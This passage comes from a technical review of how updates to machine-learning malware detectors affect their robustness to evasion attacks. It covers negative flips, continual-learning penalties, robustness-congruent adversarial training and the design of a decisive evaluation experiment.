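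PGD would need perturbation limits below 2/255, because at 2/255 it already evades AdvDA every time, so any benefit from alignment would not show. The experiment would be quick, since running MalGuise on a month's target training files took about half an hour with 30 parallel processes.

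## How to measure what an update does to robustness

Researchers who agree on the attack can still disagree about whether an update reduced robustness, because they may measure it differently. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files before an update and 950 after it, and in both cases 600 stay detected under attack. The attack success rate rises from 33.3% (300 of 900) to 36.8% (350 of 950), so the detector seems less robust by that measure, even though it still detects 600 of the 1,000 files under attack.

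It helps to split the files by which version of the detector detects them before the attack. In the table, a file missed before the attack also counts as missed after it, since the attacker can leave it unaltered.

| Detected unaltered by | Files | Still detected under attack, before update | Still detected under attack, after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 880 | 590 | 585 |
| Old version only | 20 | 10 | 0 |
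| Updated version only | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All files | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

On the 880 files that both versions detect, the attack success rate is 33.0% before the update and 33.5% after it. Most of the rise in the overall success rate comes from the 70 newly detected files, 55 of which evade the updated detector when attacked. The old detector missed all 70 without any attack, so the update did not make it easier for them to evade detection.

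But the two groups of 600 survivors may not be the same files. Suppose 80 of the old survivors no longer withstand the attack, and 80 other files now do. Then the detector has lost its robustness on 8% of the malware, although every total is unchanged.

### Negative flips and forgetting

A negative flip is an input that the old model judged correctly and the updated model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, use flips to show what the usual measure of forgetting leaves out. Let NFR and PFR be the shares of inputs that flip negatively and positively. Then

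accuracy after = accuracy before − NFR + PFR

and so

forgetting = accuracy before − accuracy after = NFR − PFR

Continual-learning researchers often measure forgetting against the best of all earlier models. The identity then holds only if the best one is the model just before the update.

In the example without an attack, 2% of the malware flips negatively and 7% positively. Forgetting is −5%, so detection improved by five points, but the new detector misses 20 files that the old one caught. Under attack, both rates are 8% and forgetting is zero. Robust backward transfer, the measure of forgetting used to test FLAIR, also subtracts gains from losses, so it can be zero even when the detector loses robustness on many individual files.

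### Malware that slips back after an update

Ghiani and colleagues counted negative flips on three collections of Android apps. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and Tesseract covers 2014 to 2018. On both, they updated a detector on each successive three months of apps, then compared its verdicts with the previous version's on held-out apps from that period and all earlier ones. On the third, AZ-Class, they trained a classifier to recognize ten more malware families at each update, up to 100.

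They tested replay, EWC and three other continual-learning strategies. A-GEM uses stored apps to correct the direction of each training step. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. The table gives the results for a small neural network, and each arrow shows the effect of adding a penalty on changed outputs.

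| | ELSA, malware that flips | ELSA, detection rate | Tesseract, malware that flips | Tesseract, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 92.3% |
| New data only | 3.2% → 1.1% | 84.0% → 83.7% | 2.9% → 1.8% | 84.9% → 81.3% |
| Replay | 2.8% → 1.0% | 83.2% → 81.9% | 2.3% → 1.3% | 85.7% → 81.4% |
| A-GEM | 3.5% → 1.8% | 83.5% → 82.0% | 2.8% → 2.5% | 85.1% → 78.0% |
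| EWC | 3.4% → 1.2% | 83.9% → 83.6% | 2.9% → 1.8% | 84.9% → 81.5% |
| SI | 3.4% → 1.2% | 83.9% → 83.1% | 2.9% → 1.8% | 85.0% → 81.2% |
| LwF | 1.5% → 1.0% | 84.5% → 82.1% | 1.9% → 1.6% | 84.6% → 79.9% |

A-GEM, EWC and SI had slightly more flips on ELSA than training on new data with no protection. A linear model did worse, with flips of up to 6.4%. Ghiani and colleagues summarise the range as 3% to 6% of previously detected malware, but their formula divides by all the malware in the test. The share of previously detected malware would therefore be a little higher (about 4% instead of 3.4% for SI on ELSA).

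Among the methods without the penalty, training on all the data so far gave the fewest flips and the highest detection rate. This suggests that most of the flips came from losing access to old data and were not needed to adapt to new malware.

The penalty, called positive-congruent training, adds this term to the loss:

λ Σ (α + β · [old model correct on x]) · ½ ‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

The bracket is 1 if the old model classified x correctly and 0 otherwise. Ghiani and colleagues say the penalty cuts flips by up to half, but their tables show some larger reductions. For the linear model just mentioned, it reduced flips from 6.4% to 1.9%.

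A low flip rate isn't enough to recommend an update, because a detector that never changes has no flips. With the settings used here (α = 1 and β = 0.5), the penalty also pulls the new model towards the old one on files the old one got wrong, with two thirds of the weight it gives other files, which probably slows adaptation. On current and future Tesseract apps, adding the penalty to SI cut flips from 2.1% to 0.8% but lowered the detection rate from 70.6% to 62.0%. For a larger network that reads the app's instructions, flips fell from 7.1% to 3.4% and the detection rate from 76.3% to 63.9%.

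Some of that loss may come from the threshold. In most of these tests, precision rose while detection fell, and raising a detector's threshold has the same effect. If the researchers had reset both models' thresholds to give the same false-positive rate, the penalised model might have recovered some of the missing detections.

The flips occurred on unaltered apps, so they measure lost detection, not lost robustness. The two are related in practice because new variants of Android malware families keep appearing for years. An antivirus product can recognise an exact copy of old malware by its signature, but may have to rely on the classifier if someone modifies the copy slightly.

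### Flips under attack

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended the count to attacked inputs. They count an input as a robustness negative flip if the attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. They run the attack separately against each model, so the two altered versions of an input can differ. An input that the new model gets wrong without any alteration also counts, but they found few of these.

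One experiment used seven hardened image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and treated replacing one with another as an update. The attack, a strong version of PGD, could change each pixel in 2,000 test images by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images flipped negatively.

In one replacement, the share of images that the attack defeated fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, and 6.30% of the images flipped negatively. By the identity above, 7.20% must have flipped positively. That means 126 images became vulnerable to the attack and 144 became robust to it, a net improvement of 18.

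Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), fine-tunes the new model on attacked images x′ to minimise

γ L(y, f(x′)) + α D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β [old model correct on x′] D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

L is the usual classification loss, D is half the squared distance between two models' outputs, and the three weights add up to 1. For each image, the attack searches for the x′ that maximises the whole sum. The model f_src is the new, more robust classifier before fine-tuning. RCAT therefore keeps the new model's behaviour in general and copies the old model only where the old model withstands the attack. This avoids a problem with the penalty that Ghiani and colleagues used, which encourages the new model to repeat the old model's mistakes.

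Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with that penalty and with a simple combination of the penalty and adversarial training. They used the ten replacements with the most robustness flips, out of the 14 in which the new model was better both with and without an attack. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, relative to simply swapping the models.

| | Errors on unaltered images | Negative flips, unaltered | Errors under attack | Negative flips under attack |
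|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on unaltered images | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Penalty with adversarial training | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

RCAT reduced robustness flips only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.7% on average over the ten replacements. The difference is about four images in 2,000, and in three of the ten replacements RCAT increased the flips. Unlike either alternative, though, it improved accuracy on unaltered images with almost no loss of robustness.

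The first row matters more for the dispute over updates. Fine-tuning a hardened model on unaltered images made it more accurate and reduced its ordinary flips, but badly damaged its robustness. In the worst case, errors on unaltered images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, while errors under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. The experiment involved no drift, so the training procedure alone did the damage. Tracking only accuracy and ordinary flips would have shown an improvement and missed the loss of robustness.

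The loss of robustness depended on the starting model. The classifier in that worst case lost 15 to 43 points, depending on which old model the penalty copied, while the most robust of the seven lost only 4 to 6. Testing a single hardened detector could therefore mislead readers about how fragile hardening is.

Angioni and colleagues also prove that a model trained with a constraint against flips can still approach the best available model as its training set grows. The proof assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover drift. They name malware detection as a natural next application but did not test it.

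### Choices that change the answer

The example at the start of this section shows why both versions should be tested on the same files. Li, Akil and Bertino attacked only a common malware set, the files that all nine of their models detected at a given false-positive rate. The set contained 54 to 257 files a month at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 317 to 541 at 2%. One weak model can make such a set much smaller. One of the nine detected only 31% of unaltered malware on average, so including it probably removed many files that the other eight detected. To judge one update, the set only needs to be limited to files that both the old and updated versions detect.

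A common set leaves out newly detected malware, even though detecting such malware is the reason for updating. It is best to report both attack success on the shared files and the share of all malware that stays detected under attack. In the example, attack success on the shared files is 33.0% before the update and 33.5% after, while 60% of all malware stays detected under attack both before and after. The update therefore did little harm to existing robustness but did not increase total protection against this attack.

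The evasion rate also depends on how researchers combine months. If one of two detected files evades in January and ten of 100 do in February, the average of the monthly rates is 30%, but the pooled rate is 10.8%. Herzog and colleagues pooled the months when altered files could enter training, because some of their detectors caught only a handful of malicious apps in a month.

Moving the threshold can look like a change in robustness. The original four-feature detector scored the malicious file 1.0 without an attack and 0.4 under attack, and wrongly flagged a benign file that scored 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removes the false alarm and lets the attacked file through, without changing any weights. Li, Akil and Bertino set every model's threshold on the same benign files, which prevents this problem in comparisons between models. However, their benign files have no dates, so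 they had to assume that benign software does not drift. If it does, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on old benign files could give a different rate on new ones.

McFadden and colleagues summarise clean performance by F1, which does not hold the false-positive rate fixed. If monthly updates made their hardened detectors less likely to flag apps in general, that would explain some of the rise in attack success. Resetting the thresholds each month to keep the false-positive rate constant would show how much.

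Replaying files altered against the old version flatters the update, so the attacker has to start afresh on each version, with the same budget.

Altered files also need to stay out of the updates, unless the aim is to test whether the detector learns from them. Herzog and colleagues ran the two kinds of test separately. In one version of the learning test, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector labelled it benign so confidently that analysts were unlikely to select it, which might stop the detector from learning about the attack. Attack success rose from 82.9% to 90.9% for the classifier by Chen and colleagues, but fell from 26.0% to 20.7% for DRMD. A test that mixes learning from attacks with ordinary updating could therefore show robustness rising or falling for reasons unrelated to erosion.

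A file can flip negatively only if the old version classified it correctly. An outdated detector misses much of the newest malware, so few of those files can flip, and the flip rate on them can look reassuringly low. Old malware is therefore a better test of whether existing protection survived the update, while new malware shows whether the protection extends to the malware arriving now. RobustDrop measures neither directly, because it compares a model's results in different years instead of comparing two versions on the same files.

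A similar limit applies to undefended detectors. If an attack already succeeds on 98% of the malware, at most 2% can flip negatively under attack, however harmful the update. Weaker attacks leave more room to see a change. Against the detectors without a monotone guarantee, the white-box attack by Herzog and colleagues succeeded 96.4% of the time on average, and adding code fragments at random succeeded 62.3% of the time. Running attacks at several strengths would show whether an update changes how much work evasion takes, even if a determined attacker always succeeds eventually.

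### The experiment that would decide

A decisive test needs four detectors: a hardened one and an undefended one, each with and without the update. All four would face new attacks on malware from the same month. McFadden and colleagues have tested these four combinations, but with attack policies fixed in the original training period.

The hardened and undefended detectors should start from the same training data and receive the same new labelled files. Active learning would give them different files, because it selects the files that each detector is uncertain about. Random selection, which Li, Akil and Bertino used for their 500 monthly files, avoids this problem. The test month should come after the last month used for updating. All four thresholds should give the same false-positive rate on recent benign files that none of the detectors trained on.

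The researchers would then test each version against at least two kinds of program-level attack, each at several strengths. For every malicious file, they would record whether each version detects it unaltered and under attack. The main comparison is between the two hardened versions on the files that both detect when unaltered. If attacks succeed much more often on the updated version, the update has reduced its robustness. If attacks succeed equally often on those files but also succeed on most of the newly detected ones, the updated version has kept its earlier robustness but not extended it to new malware.

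Comparing the undefended detector before and after its update shows how much an update changes attack success when there is no hardening to lose. Comparing the two updated detectors shows how much the original hardening still reduces attack success. Suppose 15% of the attacked malware evades the hardened detector before its update and 40% evades it afterward, while 95% evades the updated undefended detector. The update has then reduced robustness by 25 points, but hardening still prevents more than half of the evasions.

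Flips also determine how many files the test needs. If both versions detect n files, and the update loses some survivors and gains others, the 95% margin of error on the change in attack success is about

1.96 × √(lost + gained) / n

In the example, 70 of the 880 shared files lose their protection and 65 gain it. The margin is 2.6 points, so the observed rise of about half a point could easily be chance. If files gained and lost protection at the same rate, measuring a change to within one point would take about 6,000 shared files. Hypercube averages about 470 malicious apps a month. If both versions caught 300 of them, the margin would be just over four points. One month would be enough to confirm a loss as large as the 19 points that McFadden and colleagues measured, but smaller effects would require pooling many months.

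Retraining a detector can change its verdicts even without new data, because training involves random choices. The researchers should therefore repeat every update with several random seeds, and also retrain each detector on its old data alone. Changed verdicts would be evidence that the new data had an effect only if they were more common after the updates than after retraining on the old data.

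The test should also start soon after the original training, because detectors that aren't updated eventually miss so much malware that almost no shared files would remain to attack. Running the comparison after each of the first few monthly updates would avoid this and show whether robustness disappears at the first update or declines with each one.
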